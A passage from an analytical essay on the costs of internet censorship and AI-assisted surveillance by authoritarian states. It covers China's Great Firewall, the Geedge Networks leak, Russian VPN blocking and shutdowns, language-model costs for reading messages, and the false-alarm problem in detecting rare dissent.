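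| Inspects traffic for signs of forbidden sites or evasion tools | Their tools encrypt or disguise the traffic | Programs whose traffic happens to look suspicious |
| Slows a service until it is hardly usable | They hide from the filter which service they are using | People who need the service for work or family |
| Allows only approved sites | They find banned material on approved sites, or use another connection | Every business that isn't on the list |

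The last column shows the censor's main cost, the loss of useful traffic, which engineers call collateral damage. A filter that cut every foreign connection would stop nearly all evasion and need less equipment than a selective one, but exporters, airlines and banks could hardly work. Programmers therefore try to make evasion traffic resemble traffic that the country needs. The closer the resemblance, the more of that needed traffic the censor has to block to stop the evasion.

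### China's attempt to block random-looking traffic

Some evasion tools encrypt every byte they send, so their traffic looks like random data and has no obvious pattern for the filter to recognise. On 6 November 2021, two days before a major Communist Party meeting, users in China reported that several of these tools had stopped working. Wu, Sippe and colleagues, in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023), worked out what had changed. They sent test data from rented computers in China to others in the United States and recorded which connections failed.

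The Great Firewall, China's national filter, checked the first piece of data in each connection. It let the connection pass if that data contained enough readable text, matched a common type of web traffic or didn't look random enough. It blocked all other connections, without a description of the forbidden traffic.

The researchers estimated how much harmless traffic such rules would block by testing them on 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder between July and September 2022, without blocking anything. They expected little or no evasion traffic there. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of connections, or 9.7 million. Traffic on an American campus may differ from traffic in China, so this is a rough guide to how much harmless traffic the rules would block there.

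Even a 0.6% false positive rate is high when evasion is rare. A *false positive* is a harmless connection that the filter flags as a threat, and the *base rate* is how common evasion is among the connections searched. The table assumes that the filter catches every evading connection, and all its numbers except the 0.6% are invented.

| Case | Evading connections per million | Harmless connections blocked | Harmless share of everything blocked |
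|---|---|---|---|
| Filter applied to all traffic, 0.6% false positives | 1,000 | 5,994 | 86% |
| Same filter, only where evasion is common | 50,000 | 5,700 | 10% |
| All traffic, ten times fewer false positives | 1,000 | 599 | 37% |

China seems to have chosen something like the second row. Wu and colleagues tested 5.5 million internet addresses and found that the new blocking did not affect 98% of them. The affected addresses were mostly in data centres that rent servers to the public, where people often run evasion tools. Even there, the firewall blocked only about 26% of suspicious connections, though after a block it cut off further attempts to reach the same server for three minutes.

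If traffic were spread evenly over all addresses, these limits would reduce the share of ordinary connections harmed from 0.6% to about 0.003%. Traffic isn't spread evenly, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Blocking at random angers fewer bystanders, and the researchers suggest that it also saves computing power. It doesn't make the filter more accurate, because it spares evaders at the same rate as everyone else.

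The researchers passed their findings to the developers of the main evasion tools, who began using countermeasures in January 2022. These helped millions of users and reportedly still worked in February 2023. In slides from a later talk on the study, Wu says this form of blocking ended on 15 March 2023, two days after parliament's annual session closed. The authorities may have dropped it because it no longer blocked much traffic, or because the sensitive period was over.

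Earlier rounds of the contest had lasted longer. From May 2019 the firewall sent test messages to suspected servers to check whether they responded like evasion tools. By September 2020 developers had made several tools resistant to this, which then worked for more than a year. The 2021 blocking was an advance for the censor, but a few teams of programmers found a way around it in about two months. It had also been cheap to run, so the quick workaround doesn't show that China's spending was rising.

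### What the Geedge leak showed

On 11 September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of internal files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that builds national internet filters, appeared online. *Geedge & MESA Leak* (Wu, 2025) calls this the largest document leak in the history of the Great Firewall. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the firewall. Many of the company's researchers came from MESA, a laboratory at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the state had already paid for part of the research and training before Geedge opened in 2018.

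Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that journalists and human rights groups spent almost a year reviewing more than 100,000 of the documents. One of these groups, InterSecLab, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it couldn't identify. Geedge also worked on systems for Xinjiang and other Chinese regions.

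Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device that telecom operators install to scan, filter or block traffic. Other programs let security officials search for people who use VPNs. According to Tong and Cai (2025), in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, customers decide what to block, while Geedge updates the underlying system remotely from China. Geedge also keeps a shared database of servers people use to evade blocking, so once one customer discovers a server, the others can block it almost immediately.

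Selling one system to many states spreads the fixed cost of development. Tong and Cai found little information on prices, so the numbers here are invented. If development costs 100 million a year and each country's installation and upkeep cost 10 million, a single customer pays 110 million. With five customers, each pays 30 million, and with twenty, each pays 15 million. The cost per country cannot fall below the 10 million for local work.

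Installing and running the system takes substantial local work. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) describes plans for equipment in 26 data centres belonging to 13 internet companies, with command centres in Yangon and Naypyidaw. Geedge's technicians first came to survey the network and train officials. The offer included three years of free support with monthly updates, after which the ministry was expected to buy a support package that included two Geedge engineers stationed in Myanmar. Two engineers for a country with 33 million internet users is a tiny staff compared with the Stasi's 2,192 postal inspectors, though that count leaves out the local officials who run Myanmar's system.

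Evasion has changed what governments have to buy. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) explains that internet companies once bought a standard program, loaded a list of banned sites and left it alone. Static lists no longer work well enough, so governments now pay a specialist firm to send a team and install the system. A one-off purchase has become a running cost. This is some of the clearest evidence that evasion makes censorship more expensive, although the new systems also do far more than the old ones.

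The market for filters also makes it harder to cut a government off from them, because another supplier can step in. In Pakistan, Geedge apparently replaced Sandvine, a Canadian competitor. The United States put Sandvine on a sanctions list in February 2024, according to The Globe and Mail. China and Russia both export this kind of technology. The Insider reports that Russia shared technology with the Iranian mobile operator Ariantel to help Iran build its own version of SORM, the Russian system for intercepting calls and internet traffic.

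However, governments that share a system also share its weaknesses. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026) describes how researchers used the leaked code to build and run their own copy of the gateway, and matched its quirks to parts of the Great Firewall. Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (2026) reports that the researchers found a patchwork of copied and fragile code, in which an update to the list of recognised apps could make a core program restart. The gateway's complexity makes it hard to evade but also hard to maintain, much as Tainter would expect. Anyone who finds a bug in it may be able to use the bug against several governments at once.

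### Russia accepts more damage

Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, has its own filtering equipment inside telecom operators' networks, and in 2026 it filtered traffic much less cautiously than China had in 2021. AppleInsider.ru's *В России началась новая волна блокировок VPN* (2026) describes how the blocking spread. In the summer, it mainly hit large VPN services with thousands of customers. In August, the regulator began cutting off whole ranges of addresses at hosting companies. By early November, users were complaining that it had blocked private servers shared by only two or three people.

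On 5 June some ordinary sites hosted by Beget, TimeWeb, Selectel and other companies also became partly unavailable, and administrators lost remote access to their servers. The messaging app Delta Chat stopped working because its traffic resembled that of an evasion tool, although the app didn't contain one.

The government has also blocked WhatsApp and is pushing people towards state-backed apps. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) follows an interior designer in Moscow who turns on a VPN to write to friends abroad, then turns it off to buy a train ticket because the railway's website bars VPN users. She then checks messages from clients on a second phone. The railway's rule costs the government almost nothing and makes using a VPN less convenient for her, though it doesn't stop her from using one.

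### Shutdowns and approved sites

Russian authorities often switch off mobile internet. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. They lasted from a few hours to three days and mostly left wired connections working. The count comes from Amnezia, a VPN provider with an interest in publicising the problem. *In Buryatia, mobile internet will be blocked* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, cites a monitoring group that records mobile blockages in 60 to 70 regions every day. The two counts evidently define a disruption differently.

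Not all of this is political control. Russian officials say the shutdowns protect against Ukrainian drones, some of which they believe use mobile networks for guidance, and Ukraine did attack airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. But in Buryatia, about 4,500 kilometres from Ukraine, restrictions are due to last until the war ends, although the region has had no drone warning since the full-scale invasion began. Whatever its official purpose, a shutdown also stops people from sending videos of a protest.

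To limit the damage, the government keeps a list of sites that still work during mobile shutdowns, including banks, shops, delivery services, maps, news sites and government portals. In November 2026 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said the list had reached about 900 entries and could not grow forever, according to the technology site ixbt.com.

An approved list blocks everything new until officials allow it, so they no longer have to find each new evasion server, as they do with a blocklist. The burden instead grows with the number of useful services the economy needs, and in a complex economy somebody will always have a good reason to request another addition. They also have to police the sites they approve. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that officials had to act against approved sites carrying banned material,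 including advertisements for VPNs.

Iran has gone further for short periods. In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, it cut off nearly all foreign traffic for about a week while many domestic services kept working. Domestic replacements for foreign services lower the cost of such a shutdown, but the country first has to pay to build them, and its companies still lose their foreign customers during the shutdown.

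### Estimating what a shutdown costs

A common way to estimate the loss from a shutdown is to multiply the daily output that depends on the internet by the share cut off and the number of days. If online business in a region produces 1 billion a day and a two-day shutdown stops 60% of it, the estimated loss is 1.2 billion. This estimate can be too high, because customers may buy the same things a day later or use a wired connection. It can also be too low, because it leaves out losses from firms that move abroad after repeated shutdowns.

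Shutdowns and blocking cost the state less than they cost the economy as a whole. Russia's budget figures for 2026 imply an economic output of about 240 trillion roubles. If shutdowns and blocking cost 0.2% of that, a figure invented for illustration, the country would lose 480 billion roubles, about an eighth of planned federal spending on security. But federal revenue is only about 17% of output, so if it fell in proportion, the treasury would lose roughly 80 billion. Security spending as a share of federal revenue would rise by about 0.02 percentage points.

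Shutdowns would therefore have to do many times more damage before they seriously weakened the state's ability to pay its police. Most of the loss falls on companies and their customers, whose anger may still endanger the regime.

### Whose costs rise?

Censors and developers of evasion tools both face higher costs than they did when a list of banned sites was enough. Censors now need more engineers, updates and approved lists, and their blocking causes more collateral damage. Developers have to keep rewriting their software, and The Globe and Mail notes that free tools such as Psiphon and Tor depend heavily on grants, many of which the United States froze in 2025. However, these developers, like the firewall's builders, can spread their fixed costs, because one repair can serve millions of people.

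Users can't share the work of getting around a block. AppleInsider.ru reports that some Russians have to set up their connection again every couple of days. If, to use invented numbers, ten million people spent an average of five minutes a day on this, they would use as much time as about 100,000 full-time workers. No filter needs nearly that many staff. A censor who wants only partial control can therefore gain from blocking even when every tool eventually works again, because some users give up with each round of repairs.

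Other rules can shift costs to people who never evade blocking. From April 2027, Russia plans to cut off phones that are missing from a state register. UA.News' *W Rosji zaczną odłączać niezarejestrowane smartfony od sieci komórkowej* (2026) cites a trade official's estimate that smartphones could cost up to 40% more than today's cheapest offers. The government says the register is meant to curb illegal imports and the use of SIM cards in drones, but the rules also let the security services block a phone without a court order.

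Collateral damage per evader caught rises when evasion traffic becomes harder to tell apart from other traffic, which depends on the quality of the tools rather than on how many people use them. More evasion doesn't always increase the damage. As the earlier table shows, a filter hits a smaller share of harmless connections where evasion is common.

### What AI changes on each side

AI could reduce collateral damage by classifying traffic more accurately. In the table, cutting false positives to a tenth lowers the harmless share of blocked connections from 86% to 37%. This is a large improvement, but the remaining errors would still give the censor a reason to concentrate on a few data centres. A better classifier would also let the censor search more widely for the same amount of damage, a rebound effect.

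Speed is a harder problem, because a filter has to judge an enormous number of connections as they happen. Technical experts told The Insider that Russia's filtering equipment lacks the computing power to run all that traffic through complex AI models in real time. But it can store some traffic, let a model analyse it later and add suspicious addresses to a blocklist. AppleInsider.ru says some specialists credit AI with Russia's faster detection of small servers, but it found no names or documents to support this, and stricter ordinary rules could produce the same result.

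Developers of evasion tools can use AI too. They could test disguised traffic against their own classifier before releasing a tool, or search Geedge's leaked code for bugs. Good disguises are difficult to make, since earlier research cited by Wu and colleagues found that imitations of ordinary traffic tend to fail on small details. But the censor can't see which classifier errors the developers have found until users are already getting through.

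If a disguise became perfect, even the best classifier could not detect the disguised traffic. The censor would then have to allow it or block it along with the useful traffic it resembled. Russia does the latter with its list of 900 sites, which works without AI.

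## How cheap does AI make it to watch one more person?

Following someone secretly around a city used to take a team of police officers. Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated what this cost, and how much technology had reduced it, after the US Supreme Court ruled in 2012 on a GPS tracker that police had attached to a suspect's car for 28 days. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, compared several ways for federal agents to track one person around the clock for that long:

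| Method | Cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars with one agent each | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car with two agents, following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

An FBI agent cost about $50 an hour in pay and benefits, so the five-car team cost $250 an hour in labour, plus $25 an hour to run the cars. The team needed five cars so that one was in position whichever way the suspect turned. The $240 for the GPS device covers a $40 monthly subscription and four hours of agents' time. One agent had to fit and later remove the device while another kept watch. The $30 is what Sprint charged the police per month for each phone.

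Most of the savings came from taking agents off the street. The beeper, a small radio transmitter, cut the team from five agents to two, but those two had to stay on duty, so the cost fell by only about 60%. The GPS device needed agents only at the beginning and end, so its hourly cost fell the longer it stayed on the car. For a single day it cost $10 an hour, which is apparently why *The Cost of Surveillance* calls it 28 times cheaper than assigning officers. Over 28 days it was 770 times cheaper.

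The phone companies' charges date from 2009 and the other figures from about 2013. A government that owns the phone company may pay nothing. The estimates cover the marginal cost of knowing where one more person is. They leave out the price of the cars and devices, and the time it takes someone to go through the results and work out what the suspect was doing there.

The high cost of surveillance used to protect people's privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the 2012 case that only an unusually important investigation could once have justified four weeks of constant tracking. After the ruling, the FBI in many cases replaced its GPS trackers with teams of six to eight agents, which restored some of the old cost. Soltani warns that once the cost of tracking approaches zero, only the law will limit it. Dictators can usually change or ignore the law.

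### From collecting data to making an arrest

Tracking a car is only part of surveillance. A police force also has to store what it collects, identify the people in it, interpret what they say or do, and act on the result. Each stage has its own fixed and marginal costs.

| Stage | Main fixed costs | Cost of one more person | What AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Cameras, links to phone companies | Almost nothing if the person already carries a phone | Little |
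| Storing | Data centres | Very low for text, higher for video | Little |
| Identifying | Databases of faces and names | A moment of computing | Vision models match faces without a human |
| Interpreting | Computers, adapting and testing a model | A little more computing | Language models read text that once needed a human reader |
| Acting | Police stations, courts, prisons | Officers' time | Little so far |

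Collecting data on people became cheap before modern AI, largely because people bought phones and put their conversations on them. Storing text is cheap too. If each person writes and receives 1,500 words a day, a million people produce about 8 gigabytes a day, and a year of their messages fits on one hard drive. Video takes far more space. One street camera recording at two megabits a second fills about 22 gigabytes a day.

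Vision models changed the third stage. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (Feldstein, 2019) describes how a Malaysian security force planned to compare images from officers' body cameras with a central database, using software from the Chinese company Yitu. Zimbabwe reportedly signed a deal with another Chinese company, CloudWalk, that included building a national image database. Such a database is a large fixed cost, but once it exists, checking one more face costs very little.

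Feldstein also mentions software that searched social media for signs of opposition, so automated interpretation is older than today's language models. But a program that looks for particular words finds every message about meeting in a square, including those from people going there for lunch. A language model can use the rest of the conversation to tell whether people are meeting for lunch or for a protest, at least some of the time, which used to require a person.

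### Reading the messages of a million people

Companies charge for language models by the token. Suppose each person's messages come to 2,000 tokens a day, about 1,500 English words, and a model costs $0.10 per million tokens. A million people produce 2 billion tokens a day:

**2,000 tokens × 1,000,000 people × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $200 a day**

That is $73,000 a year, or about 7 cents per person. The assumed price is realistic for a simple model. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

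Human readers would be far more expensive. At six minutes per person watched, reading the same messages would take 100,000 hours, or 12,500 people working eight hours every day. Paid 4,500 yuan a month, like the bag screeners in China's metro stations, they would cost roughly $8 million a month, compared with $6,000 for the model.

A stronger model costs more, but the police don't need to use it on everyone. The simple model can read everything and flag the 1% of people whose messages look most suspicious. If a stronger model at $25 per million tokens then reads those 10,000 people's messages, that adds $500 a day, for a total of $700. Having the stronger model read everyone's messages would cost $50,000 a day.

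The cost also rises if the model needs context. "Same place as last time" means nothing without the earlier messages, so a model might have to read the past 30 days of conversation every day. That would raise the cost from $200 to $6,000, which is still about $2 per person per year.

### Why it is cheaper to watch everyone

A state also has to pay for engineers, connections to phone companies and software before it can read anything. Suppose these fixed costs come to $10 million a year, an invented figure, and reading costs 7 cents per person:

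| People watched | Total per year | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10.0 million | $1,000 |
| 1 million | $10.1 million | $10 |
| 100 million | $17 million | $0.17 |

Increasing the number of people watched from 1 million to 100 million raises the total cost by only about 70%. Bankston and Soltani likewise noted that the cost per person of mass tracking approaches zero as the number of targets grows.

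Human surveillance needs about as many officers for a second target as for the first, so a police force can save a lot of money by watching only a few people. This is one reason China's mass watch lists cover only about 1% of the population. With automated reading, a short list saves almost nothing, so the police may not bother to draw one up first.

### What the $200 leaves out

The calculation assumes that the police can already read the messages. Some apps encrypt messages so that only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt them. A government then has to hack the phones, force the company to change its app, or push people onto a different app, as Russia is doing with its state-backed apps. Each of these costs more than reading the messages, and banning a popular app can anger people who never discuss politics.

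Speech, photographs and video also have to go through a model, which usually takes more computing than text. People who know that software scans their messages may talk in person instead.

The $200 also leaves out storage, the model's mistakes and the officers who follow up on what it flags. In most countries the officers will cost far more than the tokens.

### Language models in use

There is still little published evidence of states using language models this way. In March 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had trained a language model on large numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone conversations and text messages. It was not clear whether the unit had started using the model.

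OpenAI has reported two attempts, both connected with China, to use ChatGPT to help develop surveillance systems. In February 2025 it said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on code for a tool to monitor social media for protests in Western countries. The users claimed that the tool's reports went to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records.

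These requests show that people wanted such tools, but not that the tools worked or that any police force used them widely. OpenAI also sees only what people ask its own models. A government that wants secrecy can download an open-weight model, one that its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on its own computers, so there are probably more cases than the public knows of.

Older kinds of AI surveillance are much better documented. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in six countries, including number-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. Citing earlier research, it says that AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of surveillance, but its own comparison is about how the systems were designed and run.

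### Does the work get cheaper along with the tokens?

A lower price per token doesn't always make the work cheaper, because a newer model may use more tokens for the same job. Reasoning models, for example, write out long intermediate steps before they answer. If the price per token halves while the number of tokens triples, the job costs 50% more.

Even the price per token is hard to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the token price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, after adjusting for quality, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers models of all levels of ability.

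Zhu also finds that a model's price hardly changes once it is on sale. Nearly all of the decline comes from new models that do more for a similar price, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. A police force that wants the savings therefore has to keep switching models and test whether each new one understands local slang.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole test, including the extra tokens newer models use. For the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. But the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

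More recent figures also show the price of a fixed level of AI performance falling rapidly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that it has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of that research, gives the example of a difficult science exam. Answering 75% of the questions correctly cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The fall slows from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

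Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task rose or fell, and withdrew an earlier result on the question. This doesn't contradict Roodman, because Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Roodman's research. The data also rely on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

The slower rates are probably the most relevant to reading ordinary messages, since simple models can already do much of it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the lowest range of scores on a science test fell only 1.7-fold a year. That is still a fall of 41% a year, compared with the 6.25% needed to keep the burden of control level in the imaginary state at the beginning. But the 6.25% applied to the whole unit cost, and reading is only one part of it.

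All of these studies use exams, programming problems or games. None tests whether a model can recognise a planned protest in a conversation full of private jokes, so doing that reliably could cost much more. Nils H. Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, also objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be due to a subsidy. A state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't get this subsidy directly. Gundlach and colleagues found that such models were among the best value at low and medium prices, which suggests that the low prices don't depend entirely on investors.

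Longer work, such as investigating a suspect, costs more than reading messages. Redwood Research argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that advanced models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks they complete successfully half the time. At that rate, a model would do an hour's work for $3 where a professional costs $100. That is much cheaper than the professional, but perhaps not much cheaper than a poorly paid official, since a Chinese bag screener earns about $4 an hour.

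### Has cheaper watching lowered security budgets?

When something gets cheaper, people often use more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use, because it became worthwhile to put engines in more places. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the same rebound effect in AI, with token use growing more than 25-fold in a year as prices fell. If the price had fallen by 90%, total spending would still have risen more than 2.5-fold.

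The rebound in surveillance could be large, because a police force that can afford to read every message may also start to transcribe phone calls, search old messages and analyse video. This growth has some limit, since people write only so much in a day and rereading it adds little. Acting on the results doesn't reach a limit as early, because finding more suspects gives the police a reason to ask for more officers.

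The budgets covered so far show no clear savings from cheaper surveillance. China's security spending kept rising as camera systems spread, though not as a share of government spending. In Xu's study, counties with digital surveillance spent more on security than the others. Neither result proves a rebound effect, because Chinese wages also rose and Xu's counties may have spent the extra money on more arrests rather than more surveillance.

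Language models are also too recent to explain most of these budgets, and using them to read messages would add little to the spending anyway. At 7 cents per person, reading the messages of all 1.4 billion people in China would cost about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.05% of the country's planned internal-security spending in 2025. Even if the cost were twenty times as high, it would be about 1%.

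Automated reading wouldn't save much either, because no state ever paid people to read everyone's messages. Doing that by hand in China would take 17.5 million readers, almost nine times the number of uniformed police. Judge Richard Posner, whom Bankston and Soltani quote, made a similar point when he compared mass GPS tracking to hiring another 10 million police officers to follow every vehicle in the United States. A government saves money only where it already pays people for work that a machine can do, as the Guangzhou metro did before it replaced most of its X-ray screeners.

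## What stays expensive once watching is cheap?

Once a computer can read a million people's messages for a few hundred dollars a day, most of the remaining expense comes after it flags a person, when somebody has to find out whether that person is planning anything. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this problem, which they call the "calibration dilemma", limits how much AI can help a dictator.

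Software that looks for opponents typically gives each person a score, and the police choose the score at which it raises an alarm. A low threshold flags many harmless people, while a high one misses more real opponents. Airport staff face the same tradeoff with a metal detector, which will miss some small knives unless it is sensitive enough to react to belt buckles.

### Ten thousand false alarms

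Suppose that 100 people out of a million are secretly organising a revolt, and that the software correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It finds 99 of the 100, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 innocent people. Only about one in 102 people it flags is a real threat.

If an officer needs 15 minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes over 2,500 hours. At the $4 an hour that a Chinese bag screener earns, that costs about $10,000, or fifty times as much as reading the messages with a simple model. Doing it every day would occupy about 316 officers on eight-hour shifts, which is more than a fifth of the roughly 1,430 uniformed police China has per million inhabitants.

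The table compares this system with two alternatives, whose figures are also invented:

| System | Real threats found | Innocent people flagged | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate, low threshold | 99 | 9,999 | 2,525 |
| Same system, high threshold | 60 | 1,000 | 265 |
| Better system | 99 | 100 | 50 |

Raising the threshold saves about nine-tenths of the work, but 40 of the organisers escape notice instead of one.

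### Would better software solve the problem?

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. In the last row of the table, the software wrongly flags only one harmless person in 10,000. It then raises about 100 false alarms instead of 9,999, and half of the people it flags are real threats. Six or seven officers could check them all in a day. The police would still have to choose a threshold, but the tradeoff would be small.

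So a lot depends on how accurate real systems can become. One cheap way to improve accuracy is to have a stronger model check everyone the first one flags. If this model is also right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the first model's, it clears all but about 100 of the 9,999 innocent people and still flags 98 of the 99 real threats.

But two models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Both could wrongly flag a novelist drafting a scene about a coup. If half of the false alarms were mistakes that both models make, more than 5,000 innocent people would still be under suspicion after the second check. An officer can get different evidence by visiting the novelist or asking his neighbours, so there is good reason to keep paying officers.

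The police would also have trouble finding out how accurate their software is. To be 95% sure that it wrongly flags fewer than one harmless person in 10,000, they would have to test it on about 30,000 harmless people without a single false alarm. That is feasible, but measuring how many opponents the software misses is much harder, because nobody has a list of the ones who were never caught. When the police detain someone before he acts, they also never learn whether he would have acted.

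Errors can also add up over time. If the software flagged a random 1% of harmless people each day, it would flag 63% of them at least once within 100 days. If it kept flagging the same people, the police could clear them once and ignore later alerts, but they would then miss any who later became a threat.

Rarity matters much less once a protest has happened. Suppose the police film 900 protesters and 100 passers-by at a demonstration. Software that is right 99% of the time would flag 891 of the protesters and one passer-by. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone. AI therefore helps more with partial control than with total control.

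### Letting software act on its own alerts

A government could save on officers by letting software act without them. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes a city-management system that the Chinese company Lenovo introduced in March 2025. In it, one AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself, coordinates several others. Lenovo chose Wuyishan and Yichang to try it first.

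Weber imagines a police officer telling such a system to prevent a protest from happening again. The system would identify the participants, bar them from public transport for two days and message their friends to keep away. For now, people still approve the crucial decisions in both cities, but barring one more person from the trains would cost the state almost nothing.

Some automatic penalties already take little labor to impose. In September 2025, a live broadcast picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and immortality. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a joke about the conversation. The censors kept the joke from reaching the colleague without having to send anyone to the user's home.

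Automatic punishment shifts the burden of mistakes onto the people wrongly punished. In the example of a million people, it would strand almost 10,000 innocent travellers to stop 99 organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this to cause resentment and to teach people that obedience doesn't keep them safe, which also weakens the threat of punishment.

But the anger may not be enough to endanger a regime. *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression* notes that autocrats routinely repress people in seemingly arbitrary ways, despite the conventional view that this risks an outcry. In Xinjiang the authorities combined mass internment with what PRIO describes as AI-driven risk scoring, and the party is still in power. How much a false alarm harms a ruler depends on who is wrongly flagged and whether they can do anything about it.

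### How people and officials distort the data

People change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists painted their faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Software trained on last year's slang gradually becomes less accurate, so the police have to keep collecting new examples and retraining it.

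As with internet blocking, evading surveillance has drawbacks for the people who do it. Someone who leaves his phone at home is harder to track, but he also can't receive a message about where to meet.

Local officials distort the data to serve their own interests. They have a reason to suppress alerts when Beijing rewards stability, and they may exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell the software may also overstate how reliable it is.

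According to Weber, AI may reduce this agency cost because cameras can send pictures directly to senior officials, bypassing local officials who might play down a riot. He says the party can already monitor regions with more than 20% of China's population on a single pair of screens. But a camera can't record what people think of the government. Direct control also means the party can no longer let people blame local officials for their troubles, as it has long done.

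A large crowd can surprise officials even when they have been watching it. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan province took up cycling 65 kilometres overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng for breakfast. According to Weber, the authorities could follow the rides with cameras and drones for weeks, yet the scale still shocked them. The students carried Chinese flags, and the pictures could not show whether the fad would become political.

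### Learning from people who keep quiet

Software learns to recognise dissent from examples, but repression makes examples scarce because censors delete some and fear stops people from writing others. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, the political scientist Eddie Yang (2024) calls this an "authoritarian data problem".

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how Yang used a real company's model for detecting politically sensitive content to score 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. In his conference abstract *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, and that training on more of the same censored data barely improved it.

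Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped much more, because they contained opinions that Weibo users avoided. Censors can therefore ease the problem with data from freer countries. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, doubts that this will solve it, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that are rare abroad. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors have fewer coded phrases to learn from.

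Newer language models may also have less trouble than the software Yang tested, since their training data often includes uncensored text from many countries. But that data still has gaps. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained simple language software on two Chinese encyclopedias, the censored Baidu Baike and the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two versions linked very different adjectives to ideas such as democracy and collective action. Yang says Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia only 1.3 million, so the training data for a model that used both would include far more entries from the censored one.

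Successful prevention shrinks the record of protests even further. If the police close a square whenever they expect a march, most of the marches that take place are ones they didn't expect. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) shows in a model that preventive repression makes protest less predictable.

AI has not completely replaced human censors. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examined an automated system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human-led censorship. Its main strength was profiling large numbers of users and sorting information. Human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases, according to Law, who adds that nobody knows whether AI has significantly reduced the total cost of stability maintenance.

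A reader of Farrell's article objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, relying on local officials and informants. The objection is fair, and it applies to any regime content with partial control. Poor data mainly hurts a ruler who wants to use AI to predict and prevent revolts.

### China's health codes and the protests of 2022

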